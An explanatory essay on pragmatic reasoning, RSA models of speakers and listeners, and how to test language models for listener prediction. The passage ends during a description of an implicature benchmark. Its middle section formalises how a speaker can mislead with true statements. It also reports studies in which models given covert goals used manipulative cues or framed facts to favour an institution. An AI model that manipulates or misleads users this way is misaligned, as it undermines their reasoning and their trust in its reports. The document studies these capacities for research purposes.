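# Pragmatic reasoning about listeners in large language models

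## How speakers and listeners reason about each other

Pragmatics is the study of how context and a speaker's purpose add to the literal meaning of words. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." The literal meaning of her answer doesn't rule out her going, but Alan learns that she isn't, because he can see only one good reason for her to mention work. Barb doesn't need to say "no" because she expects him to work this out.

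Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write replies like Barb's and respond to them as Alan would, but how they do it is much less clear. A model might choose its words by predicting what a reader will infer from them, as Barb seems to. Or it might reproduce ways of talking that were common in its training text, without predicting anything about a reader. The difference matters in practice because a system that can predict what people will infer can use that ability to inform or steer them. To tell the two apart, researchers need an account of what Alan and Barb are doing that is precise enough to test. Most start from one that philosophers and psychologists developed for people.

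### Grice on what speakers leave unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice laid the foundation in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that talk is usually a joint effort with some accepted direction, and proposed that people expect one another to contribute what that direction requires at the time. He called this the cooperative principle and grouped its maxims into four categories: Quantity (give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more), Quality (don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear, brief and orderly). Grice thought the maxims described ordinary sensible conduct, not just the use of language. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

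An implicature, in Grice's terminology, is something a speaker conveys without saying it. In one of his examples, a man standing by his stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut or had no petrol, so the driver can conclude that the passer-by thinks it may well be open. In another example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job and praises only his English and attendance. The teacher knows the pupil's work and knows that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and doesn't want to write that down.

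Grice's definition of conversational implicature requires that the hearer can find a belief that makes sense of the speaker's words, and that the speaker thinks the hearer can find it. In his general pattern for working out an implicature, the hearer reasons that the speaker "knows (and knows that I know that he knows)" that this belief is needed to make sense of the remark. Each party is therefore thinking about the other's thinking. Grice did not require anyone to go through these steps, however. He allowed that a hearer may grasp an implicature by intuition, as long as an argument could replace the intuition.

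Barb's reply conveys "no" only because of what Alan asked. If he had asked what she was doing that day, he would have learned from the same sentence only that she was going to work. Grice called implicatures that depend on one context "particularized" and those that accompany a form of words in most settings "generalized." For example, "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all athletes do. Linguists call this a scalar implicature because the speaker chose a weaker word ("some") when a stronger one ("all") was available. The word "or" has a similar effect. In logic, "p or q" is true when both parts are true, but a person who says that John will invite Mary or Jane to the prom normally suggests that he won't invite both.

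Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, which is the usual way to tell it apart from literal meaning. For example, someone can say "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do." If Barb had added that she might be able to leave early, she would no longer have implied "no", though she would still have said that she had to work. Context can also cancel an implicature, as when the speaker obviously doesn't know about the rest of the athletes and "some" no longer suggests "not all".

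Grice's explanation of "some" has a well-known gap, because his maxims alone don't explain why "all" is the alternative that hearers rule out. A speaker who says "Some athletes smoke" could also have said "Several athletes smoke" or "13% of all athletes smoke". Both are more informative, yet no hearer concludes that they are false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers answer that "some" conveys "not all" by custom, which new speakers learn from earlier ones. If they are right, a person can get from "some" to "not all" without thinking about the speaker, and a machine trained on human text can presumably do the same. Custom less easily explains what Barb meant, because her sentence has no established connection with parties.

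### The Rational Speech Act equations

Grice's maxims predict which interpretation a hearer will favor, but not how strongly. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework quantifies this preference with a family of probabilistic models in which speaker and listener reason about each other in alternating steps. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes RSA as replacing the maxims with the single assumption that speakers choose words for their usefulness to a listener. The equations below follow *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021).

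The chain of reasoning has to stop somewhere, and it stops at a literal listener, $L_0$, who uses only the literal meaning of the words and prior beliefs:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P_{L_0}(s)\cdot [\![u]\!](s)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world and $u$ is an utterance. The left side is the probability $L_0$ assigns to $s$ after hearing $u$. On the right, $P_{L_0}(s)$ is the prior, the probability $L_0$ assigned to $s$ before hearing $u$, and $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if $u$ is literally true in $s$ and 0 if it is false. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing the right side for each state by its sum over all states makes the probabilities add up to 1. $L_0$ therefore rules out the states in which $u$ is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

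Next comes the pragmatic speaker, $S_1$, who knows the true state and chooses words by predicting how $L_0$ will take them:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The logarithm measures how strongly $L_0$ will believe in the true state after hearing $u$. The speaker subtracts the utterance's cost, $C(u)$, which might represent its length. When the rationality parameter $\alpha$ is close to zero, the speaker barely distinguishes between true utterances. As $\alpha$ grows, the speaker chooses the best one more consistently. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $C(u)$ is zero for every utterance, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and $S_1$ picks each utterance in proportion to the probability that $L_0$ would then give to the true state. That probability is zero after a false utterance, so $S_1$ never uses one, and modeling a deceptive speaker requires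 a different equation.

Last is the pragmatic listener, $L_1$, who works back from the words to the state in which such a speaker would have chosen them:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\; P_{L_1}(s)$$

$L_1$ uses Bayes' rule to combine how likely each state was to begin with and how likely $S_1$ would have been to say $u$ in that state. Literal meaning affects $L_1$ only through $S_1$, who uses it to predict how $L_0$ will interpret $u$.

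The standard illustration is a reference game, a task in which a speaker describes one of several objects and a listener must pick it out. Here the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may use one word, either "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The listener hears "blue". We assume that every object is equally likely in advance, that $\alpha$ is 1 and that the words take no effort to produce.

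Hearing "blue", $L_0$ rules out the green square and assigns each of the two blue objects a probability of 0.5. If $S_1$ means the blue square, it can say "blue" or "square". Either word gives $L_0$ a 0.5 chance of choosing the right object, so $S_1$ says "blue" half the time. If $S_1$ means the blue circle, "circle" would lead $L_0$ to it with certainty, while "blue" would do so with probability 0.5. With weights of 1 and 0.5, $S_1$ says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time. $L_1$ therefore compares 1/2 for the blue square with 1/3 for the blue circle. Dividing each by their total, 5/6, gives probabilities of 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle.

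| Object | $L_0$ on hearing "blue" | Chance that $S_1$ says "blue" for it | $L_1$ on hearing "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Blue circle | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$L_1$ favors the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said so. The preference is weak because an $\alpha$ of 1 describes a rather careless speaker. If $\alpha$ were 4, $S_1$ would use "blue" for the circle only about 6% of the time, and $L_1$ would assign the blue square a probability of about 0.89.

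The prior can work against the implicature. Suppose that before hearing the speaker, $L_1$ assigns the blue circle a probability of 0.6 and each square 0.2. The weights become 0.6 × 1/3 for the circle and 0.2 × 1/2 for the blue square, so $L_1$ gives the circle a probability of two thirds. This listener has still drawn the implicature, because a listener with the same prior who relied on literal meaning alone would have given the circle 0.75. Scontras and colleagues recommend this comparison, between belief after the literal meaning and belief after the pragmatic one, to separate pragmatic inference from prior expectation. An experimenter who recorded only which object the listener picked would not detect the inference.

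The mathematics allows the alternation to continue past $L_1$. A speaker one level up, $S_2$, would choose words by predicting $L_1$ instead of $L_0$. This is recursive listener modelling, which means choosing words by predicting a listener who is reasoning about the speaker. $S_1$ does not do this, because it predicts $L_0$, which does not reason about speakers.

### Audience design and common ground

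In the game with the coloured shapes, both players see the same objects and know which words are available. Outside the laboratory, a speaker has to work out what the other person knows. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, use the term audience design for the way people fit an utterance to particular listeners, based on the knowledge and beliefs they think they share with those listeners at that moment. Listeners rely on audience design too. If Anne mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre, who may have met a dozen men, he reasons that she must have expected him to identify the right one. The only meeting they both know about was with Jacques, so he concludes that she means Jacques. Pierre is using what Clark and Murphy call the design assumption, that the speaker designed the description so that he could work out whom it refers to.

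In one experiment, a researcher stopped students on the Stanford campus and showed them a photograph of President Ronald Reagan standing beside his budget director, David Stockman. He asked some students, "You know who this man is, don't you?" They took him to mean Reagan. He asked others, "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", and only two of the 20 thought he meant Reagan. The phrase "this man" fitted both men equally well, so the students worked out which one he meant from how confident he sounded that they would know the answer.

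Speakers and listeners reason about each other using common ground, which is what people in a conversation assume they share. Grice brought the term into pragmatics in his 1967 lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* entry, and Robert Stalnaker and others developed the idea in the 1970s. Herbert Clark's entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two kinds. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group, as when two pediatricians take a good deal of medicine for granted. Personal common ground comes from experiences people have had together, above all their conversations.

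Common ground requires more than shared belief. If Ken and Maggy are to meet at the British Museum at noon, each must expect to meet there, know that the other expects it, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Nobody can think through an endless series, and even stopping at the fourth level leaves two people with 30 propositions to check, or 120 if a third person joins them. Clark (1996), in the chapter *Common ground*, adopts a solution from the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed that people need only some shared basis, such as having made the agreement aloud in each other's hearing. The endless series follows logically from that basis, but in Lewis's words it is a chain "of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Grice had also allowed that a theorist can write out an inference that a person may not actually perform.

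Researchers can easily see audience design where there is none. Speakers and listeners know much the same things, so the words that come most readily to a speaker will often suit the listener by luck. To guard against this, *Unconfounding Common Ground* requires experiments to hold the available information constant and vary only whether it is shared. If the wording changes, the speaker is responding to what the listener knows, and not merely to their own knowledge.

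### Three explanations of apt language

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The network predicts each next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the network further on instructions paired with good responses. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this stage, instruction tuning, with giving models the ability to hold a conversation. Many models get additional training that makes answers more likely if they score well with human raters or automatic checks. Nobody programs in a listener at any stage. If a model contains anything like $L_0$, it developed during training because it helped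 the model predict text or earn good scores.

Reasoning models write a passage of text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace may include a sentence about what the user will probably take a phrase to mean. Such a sentence is some evidence that the model was predicting a reader's interpretation, but it is not conclusive, because the trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

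Suppose, then, that a model has to single out the blue circle in one word, and writes "circle". At least three explanations would fit.

One possible explanation for a model writing "circle" is that it has learned which phrasings go with which contexts. People who want to pick something out tend to name the feature that the other things lack, and the training text contains many examples of this. A model could learn the habit without representing what any reader will think.

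Another is a one-step prediction of the listener, which is what $S_1$ does. The model represents, in some form, which object a listener would pick on seeing each word, and it favours the word that leads to the right object.

The third is recursive modelling. The model predicts that a reader will consider why it wrote "circle" and not "blue", and it takes this into account when choosing its word, as $S_2$ does.

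All three lead to "circle", and the probabilities barely differ. For the blue circle, $S_1$ says "circle" 67% of the time. $S_2$ says it 71% of the time, because $L_1$ gives the circle a probability of 0.4 on hearing "blue", while $L_0$ gives it 0.5. For the blue square, both speakers split evenly between "blue" and "square". A researcher counting how often a model chooses the best word would need a very large number of trials to tell $S_1$ from $S_2$, and a habit of naming the distinctive feature could produce either figure. The same problem arises when a model is the listener. It may read "some" as "not all" because it has reasoned about the speaker, or because the two occur together in its training text.

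Changing the listener's or speaker's situation while keeping the words the same can distinguish between the explanations. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment in which people interpreted statements such as "some of the letters had checks inside", and the experimenters varied whether the speaker had opened all the letters. A speaker who has opened only a few can't know whether the rest contain checks, so "some" should suggest "not all" less strongly. The participants' judgements shifted with what the speaker knew, roughly as an RSA model had predicted, whereas a fixed link from "some" to "not all" would have produced no shift.

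Passing such a test would not prove that a language model reasons about the speaker. A model trained on enough text may have learned to associate words with the circumstances in which they are used, including that "some" is less likely to imply "not all" when the speaker hasn't checked. Each new success could be explained by a more specific association. This explanation becomes less plausible only gradually, as the model succeeds in situations its training text is unlikely to have covered and as the number of separate associations needed grows.

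The way models learn doesn't settle the question in advance either. A system trained to predict the next word could learn more than associations, because people wrote most of its training text for readers. Where their wording depended on what a reader knew, a network that kept track of the reader would predict the wording better than one that didn't. Training could therefore produce any of the three, or a different one for different tasks.

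### How far people reason this way

Goodman and Frank call the RSA framework a computational-level description, a term from the vision scientist David Marr. Such a description specifies what problem the mind solves and what a good solution looks like, but not the procedure the mind uses. Many procedures could produce the 0.6 and 0.4 in the reference game without simulating a listener inside a speaker inside a listener. It would be odd to require language models to work through the RSA equations when people don't.

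According to relevance theory, a rival to Grice's account, understanding a speaker takes much less mental effort than Grice's account implies. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, illustrate this with an exchange in which Peter offers Mary coffee and she says that she doesn't want energizing drinks at that time of day. Peter considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough to be worth his attention. Since he has just mentioned coffee, the thought that coffee is an energizing drink comes first, and it immediately gives him an answer to his question. On this account, Peter attributes an intention to Mary but doesn't have to consider what else she might have said.

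Experiments have produced mixed results on how deeply people reason. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, used games with monsters and robots to classify people by the depth of reasoning their choices implied. According to Goodman and Frank, only about 15% of participants were Gricean listeners, the most demanding type, who assume that the speaker picked the most informative description. A later study, *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, repeated the task with abstract shapes and colours and 254 participants, compared with Franke and Degen's 51. Gricean listeners were the largest group in that study. The paper lists the new images and the small size of the earlier sample as possible reasons for the difference.

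People who show this kind of reasoning can be the largest group and still be a minority. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, which reviews the available evidence, gives a highest estimate of around 40%, after people have had time to get used to the game. In one of the studies it covers, more than a third of the participants answered as if they took every message literally. Models with a simpler account of the speaker often predict what people do in these games better than the full Gricean model.

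The choice of images matters because some images can lead people to the right object without any pragmatic reasoning. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, varied the materials that several earlier studies had used and asked participants how they had arrived at their answers. They found that some features of the materials had inflated scores in this way. With materials less open to this problem, the effect was somewhat smaller and the estimates for individual people were more reliable. The concern is stronger for language models, because their training data may include the experiment itself or many like it. Asking people about their strategies was informative, but a model's account of its own strategy is open to the same doubt as its reasoning trace.

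Human speakers also fall short of the ideal. Goodman and Frank point to a large body of evidence that speakers are egocentric and make mistakes. In reference games, speakers often say more than they need to, which may be a sensible precaution against a listener who misses the implicature. Strictly, the "rational" in the framework's name refers to what listeners assume about speakers. A model whose choices depart from $S_1$ may therefore be behaving less like people or more like them, and a researcher needs human data on the same task to know which.

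### Whether theories of human conversation fit language models

Some scholars doubt that this body of theory should be applied to language models. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that most research on the pragmatic abilities of models uses a theory built around people. In Grice's account, the hearer assumes that the speaker is rational, cooperative and trying to say something true, and works out what such a speaker must believe. Those assumptions may not apply to a language model. Gvoždiak cites the philosopher Emma Borg's remark that "the norm of LLM outputs is word occurrence probability, not truth". If that is correct, a test of whether a model observes Grice's maxims measures it against a purpose it doesn't have.

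Clark's work on common ground suggests a similar mismatch. In his Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry, he observes that chatbots have no biographies, belong to no professions or congregations, and share only the community of English speakers with their users. A physicist talking to a chatbot therefore can't assume from its background that it will follow a remark about leptons, even if it knows a great deal of physics.

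Gvoždiak wants to keep pragmatics but prefers probabilistic accounts, RSA in particular, because he thinks graded probabilities and the pursuit of a goal suit a neural network better than maxims and truth do. RSA fits language models less closely than this suggests. Both use probabilities, but $S_1$ raises the probability that a listener will reach the right belief, while training on text raises the probability a model assigns to the word that came next. Whether such training produces anything like $S_1$ is disputed. RSA also still relies on literal truth, through the term $[\![u]\!](s)$.

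Researchers who still use Grice reply, in effect, that a theory can supply good tests even if it isn't true of what is being tested. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a study of language-model agents that work together, uses the maxims to analyse the agents' messages, while noting that researchers widely accept that the models have no genuine intent. It therefore counts accidental breaches and the omission of important information as "flouting". For Grice, flouting was a breach so blatant that the hearer would look for a reason behind it, as in the teacher's letter of reference. An experiment using the looser definition can show whether a message gave the other agent what it needed, but not that one agent meant the other to notice a gap.

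This drawback seems acceptable in return for a test that can fail. The objection counts against inferring human intentions from a good score much more than it counts against using the equations to state what a system that predicts its listener would do. It also suggests a useful experiment. Gvoždiak draws on work by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, who argue that researchers should judge models in light of the problem they were trained to solve. They found that models do better when a task is common in the training data and when the correct output is a probable piece of text. So if a model chooses apt words by association, its choices should get worse when the listener's needs stay the same but the word that meets them is rare.

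## What manipulation requires beyond being understood

Some AI safety proposals would limit a system to answering questions, so that it could affect the world only through what people do with its answers. How much this helps depends partly on whether the system picks answers for their accuracy or for their effect on the reader, because picking them for their effect is a way of acting on people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions the possible safeguard of training a system as though its outputs did not influence certain parts of a user's state, such as beliefs or moods.

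A good explanation also depends on predicting the reader, so prediction can't be the whole problem. $S_1$ chooses every word for its effect on a listener, and the intended effect is that the listener knows the truth.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Suppose an engineer tests a new program and every test fails. Her manager, who must decide whether to release it, asks how the tests went. If she says "All of them failed", she informs him. If she adds that a missing file caused the failures and that he should release the program anyway, she is trying to persuade him, but he can see what she wants and check her reason. If she says "Some failed" because she has read only the first page of the results, she may mislead him by accident. If she has read all the results and says "Some failed" so that he will think the other tests passed, she is manipulating him on most definitions. Her words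 are the same in these last two cases, and they are true.

The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing a person's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers relevant facts and sound reasons. On this account, deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues put more weight on covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them.

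Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. Manipulation isn't always covert, since the target of nagging or a guilt trip usually knows what is happening. Nor does it always bypass reason. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that it turns the target's capacity to reason against itself. The engineer's reply fits this description well. Her manager reasons sensibly from the assumption that she would have said "all" if all the tests had failed, and she is relying on him to do so. She would have a harder time misleading him if he took her words literally.

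Whether software can manipulate anyone depends on what counts as intent. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about the system's moral status. One sign of such planning would be that the system adapts its behaviour to maintain its influence when circumstances change. An experimenter could test a language model for this by changing how the listener interprets a phrase and checking whether the model changes its wording to produce the same belief.

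Some philosophers require less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want while being reckless about how. The entry also discusses an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. Such an algorithm could settle on misleading wording without predicting what anybody will think. Whether or not this is manipulation, misleading text is therefore weak evidence of a listener model.

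### Turning a helpful speaker into a misleading one

$S_1$'s utility is the logarithm of the probability that $L_0$ gives to the true state, $s$, minus any cost. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, leave out the cost and put in place of $s$ the state that the speaker wants the listener to believe in, $s^*$:

$$U_{\text{pers}}(u; s^*) = \log P_{L_0}(s^* \mid u)$$

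The listener model stays exactly as it was. A speaker with only this goal would say whatever best produced the belief, including something false. Barnett and colleagues therefore combine it with the original goal:

$$U(u; s, s^*) = \log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) + \beta \log P_{L_0}(s^* \mid u)$$

The speaker then picks each utterance with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha U)$, as before. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the persuasive goal, and when $\beta = 0$ the speaker is $S_1$. The first term rules out false utterances, as it does for $S_1$.

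The engineer's case has three possible states: none of the tests failed, some but not all failed, or all failed. She can say "none failed", "some failed" or "all failed". Before she speaks, the manager considers the states equally likely. $\alpha$ is 1, and "some failed" is literally true if all failed.

When $L_0$ hears "some failed", it rules out "none" and gives the other two states a probability of 0.5 each. If some but not all failed, "some failed" is the only true sentence available, so $S_1$ always says it. If all failed, "all failed" has a weight of 1 and "some failed" a weight of 0.5, so $S_1$ says "some failed" a third of the time. When $L_1$ hears "some failed", it therefore gives "some but not all" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

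The engineer knows that all the tests failed and wants the manager to believe that only some did. "None failed" is false, and "all failed" would give the belief she wants zero probability. That leaves "some failed", which she will say for any positive $\beta$.

She would say "some failed" even if she expected the manager to take her literally, since 0.5 is better than zero. To count on 0.75, she has to predict $L_1$, which takes recursive listener modelling, one step beyond $S_1$. The difference would affect her decision if, say, the manager releases programs only when he is at least 60% sure that some of the tests passed. She would then expect "some failed" to work only if she predicted $L_1$ rather than $L_0$. So a language model's writing "some failed" in her position does not show that it predicts the implicature. To test that, researchers need cases like the 60% rule, where predicting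 $L_0$ and predicting $L_1$ lead to different choices.

### What suspicion does to an implicature

$L_1$ reaches 0.75 by assuming that the speaker is trying to inform. Barnett and colleagues also define a sceptical listener, who applies Bayes' rule to a speaker with an agenda:

$$P_L(s \mid u, s^*, \beta) \propto P_S(u \mid s, s^*, \beta)\, P(s)$$

Suppose the manager is certain that the engineer wants him to think some tests passed, but trusts her not to lie. He knows she would say "some failed" whether only some or all of them had failed. Her answer doesn't help him choose between those states, so he gives each a probability of 0.5. He takes "some failed" literally and no longer infers that some tests passed, which is the usual implicature.

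He may also be unsure whether she has this agenda. If he assigns probability $q$ to it and otherwise takes her for $S_1$, the probability of hearing "some failed" when all had failed is $q + (1-q)/3$. After hearing it, his belief that only some failed is $3/(4+2q)$.

| How the manager takes "some failed" | Some but not all failed | All failed |
|---|---|---|
| Literally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| As coming from an informative speaker | 0.75 | 0.25 |
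| With an even chance that she has an agenda | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Certain that she has an agenda | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suspicion can reverse the implicature as well as cancel it. If the engineer can also say "only some failed" and $\beta$ is 1, a speaker with her agenda would say it 80% of the time when it is true. So when she says "some failed" instead, the sceptical manager takes the missing stronger claim as evidence against it, and his belief that some but not all of the tests failed drops from one third to about 0.17.

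People show this effect, but only if they expect advocates to present their best evidence. Barnett and colleagues had 723 participants judge whether five hidden sticks averaged more or less than five inches, after a contestant with a known interest in the verdict revealed one of them. About two thirds had said that contestants would show their strongest stick first. When these people saw a stick that only weakly favoured the contestant's side, their belief in that side fell to an average of 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral. The average for everyone else was 50.1.

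Economists study the same conflict with signalling games, in which an informed sender sends a message and a receiver then takes an action that affects both. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium, where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone, the sender reports only which range the truth lies in. When interests conflict sharply enough, messages carry no information, which economists call babbling. According to *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), real receivers tend to trust messages too much, even when they know the sender's incentives. Even so, experiments reviewed in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) find that less information gets through as the two sides' preferences diverge.

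If a speaker and listener both know that their interests conflict and both reason perfectly, the listener will see through a misleading implicature, so the speaker won't bother with it. *Strategies of Deception* (Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, 2019) discusses the idea that people may still use misleading implicatures because they reason about each other only to a limited depth. A level-0 listener takes statements as truthful. A level-1 speaker expects such a listener and misleads them, a level-2 listener expects that speaker, and so on.

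Franke and colleagues tested whether speakers adjust to the listener's level. Their 103 participants chose descriptions of cards for a partner they believed was human. In two of the three conditions, they were trying to make the partner pick the wrong card. The partner was a program that, during training, either believed every description or always picked the opposite card. Participants who learned how it behaved used implicatures to mislead it, though generally less reliably than they used false descriptions. They did better against the partner that picked the opposite card, even though this required a double bluff. Franke and colleagues suggest that the double bluff is easy to carry out once someone has worked it out, because it only means describing the right card, while misleading a trusting partner means resisting the true description every time. Depth of reasoning is therefore a poor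 guide to how hard a task is, and a speaker may use a true description to mislead.

Barnett and colleagues' equation covers a single utterance and leaves out the credibility a speaker loses if the listener finds out. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, argue that even a speaker whose goals oppose the listener's can gain from looking cooperative. In their example, a flight attendant is asked in court whether she falsified an incident report and replies that a colleague once corrected one. A trusting listener takes this as a denial, but she hasn't made one. Honest speakers can cancel an implicature, and she can do the same if the truth comes out by saying that she never meant to deny it, just as the engineer can say that she never claimed any tests had passed.

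### Five capacities

Planned manipulation draws on several capacities, which researchers can test separately:

1. Predicting what a listener will infer from particular words.
2. Choosing words by that prediction.
3. Aiming at a belief or action other than accurate understanding.
4. Finding out what this listener believes and wants.
5. Planning over several turns of a conversation.

Cooperative speakers also predict inferences and choose words accordingly, as $S_1$ does. Evidence that a language model does both is evidence that it can make itself understood, but doesn't settle what else it might use these abilities for. A model might also predict inferences without using them to choose its words. For example, it might correctly say how a reader will take a phrase when asked, but not use that prediction when it writes.

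Helpful speakers also often find out about their listeners and plan ahead. A doctor may ask what a patient already knows and fears before explaining a diagnosis in stages. The engineer needed to do neither, because she could tell from her manager's question what he wanted to know, and one sentence was enough. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, use the term planning theory of mind for the ability to influence another's mental states to bring about an action. They contrast it with the usual tests, in which a spectator predicts what someone else will do and might succeed by association alone. In the harder version of their persuasion game, a player has to realise that the other party may have different knowledge and preferences, ask about these, decide when it has learned enough, and choose which facts to reveal. OpenAI's o1-preview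 did well only when the researchers told it the other party's beliefs and preferences.

The aim is the only item on the list that an informative speaker lacks. It seems to require little extra skill, since the misleading speaker in the equations uses the same listener model with $s^*$ in place of $s$. If a language model became very good at informing particular people, it would already have most of what it needed to mislead them.

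A speaker may say false things to help the listener. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) compares simulated speakers who want the listener to have true beliefs with others who only want the listener to choose the best available option. The first group always told the truth. The second group said false things more than half the time and earned more than twice the reward. They became more truthful when they had to communicate about a larger set of options, because more choices then depended on what the listener believed. A developer who rewarded a model for what users do next rather than for accurate answers might create a similar incentive.

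### Capacity and disposition

A system may be able to manipulate people without doing so. Carroll and colleagues similarly distinguish having an incentive to manipulate from acting on it, because a system with too little data, training or capacity may never learn to exploit the incentive. A system may also try to manipulate people without being able to. For example, a chatbot might try to frighten every user into agreeing, without understanding what a particular user will infer, and persuade nobody.

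Akbulut and colleagues measured attempts at manipulation separately from their results, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants either discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. The model always had a covert goal. The researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques in one condition, and not to deceive or invent misinformation in another. They counted its manipulative cues (propensity) and measured how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). More frequent cues were not consistently associated with greater efficacy.

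Neither measure shows whether the model predicted what a participant would infer. A participant may have changed their mind because of a good argument, and the model may have used a manipulative phrase because such phrases are common in sales talk. Since every conversation with the model involved a covert goal, the study also can't show how often the model would manipulate people without one.

Such a goal can come from an ordinary instruction. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) found in *JANUS* that models told to serve an institution's objective presented the same true facts in a more favourable order and wording. A model's disposition to mislead may therefore vary with its instructions, even if its capacity stays the same. A model that doesn't mislead anyone in an experiment may lack the disposition or the capacity, and the experimenter can tell which only by also testing whether it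 succeeds when told to try.

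## Whether models recover what a speaker implies

To use an implicature, honestly or not, a speaker has to know what people will take a remark to mean. The easiest way to test a language model for this knowledge is to show it a remark and ask what the speaker meant.

One early benchmark, *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), tested models on 600 exchanges much like Alan and Barb's. In one, Esther asks Juan to her party and he says "I have to work". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "which means no" than to "which means yes". Models that had only learned to predict text scored around 60%, against 50% for guessing. People averaged 86.2%. GPT-4 scored about 82%, and roughly matched people when it wrote out its reasoning first. Another early benchmark, *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language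 models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022), used multiple-choice questions to test seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor and white lies. The best models did well overall. When wrong, they usually chose the literal meaning over an irrelevant answer, as people do.

### Implicatures that speakers take back

A listener who has understood an implicature should also notice when the speaker withdraws it. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities with ImplicatureX, a set of 271 implicatures, each followed by a remark that cancels or weakens it. In one, Bo offers to help, and Aya says, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Bo can infer that Cai needs someone to buy drinks. If Aya adds, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now," Bo should reconsider that inference.

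The items come from four kinds of source:

- 46 are scalar implicatures of "some" from recorded telephone calls.
- 31 are discourse implicatures from Wall Street Journal articles, in which neighbouring sentences suggest something that neither states. One article mentions extensive research on Fuji apples and then new strains that age as well as Granny apples, which suggests that Fuji apples now keep as long.
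- 144 are two-line dialogues from earlier datasets, including the ones behind the two benchmarks above.
- 50 are implicatures from longer telephone conversations. A caller who says that they live close to the golf course, for instance, suggests that they play there.

A trained linguist checked every item, a second linguist checked a sample, and the researchers replaced or dropped the ones that failed. They then asked 90 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely each implicature was. Five people rated each item with the cancelling remark and five rated it without.

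The models had to say whether an interpretation of the remark was true or false. Let $b$ be the implied belief, $u$ the remark and $u^{\times}$ the remark that cancels it. A model recognises the implicature if it finds the belief more probable than its negation:

$$P(b \mid u) > P(\neg b \mid u)$$

It recognises the cancellation if the second remark lowers that probability:

$$P(b \mid u, u^{\times}) < P(b \mid u)$$

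Recognition accuracy and cancellation accuracy are the shares of items that meet each condition. Belief-update accuracy is the share that meet both.

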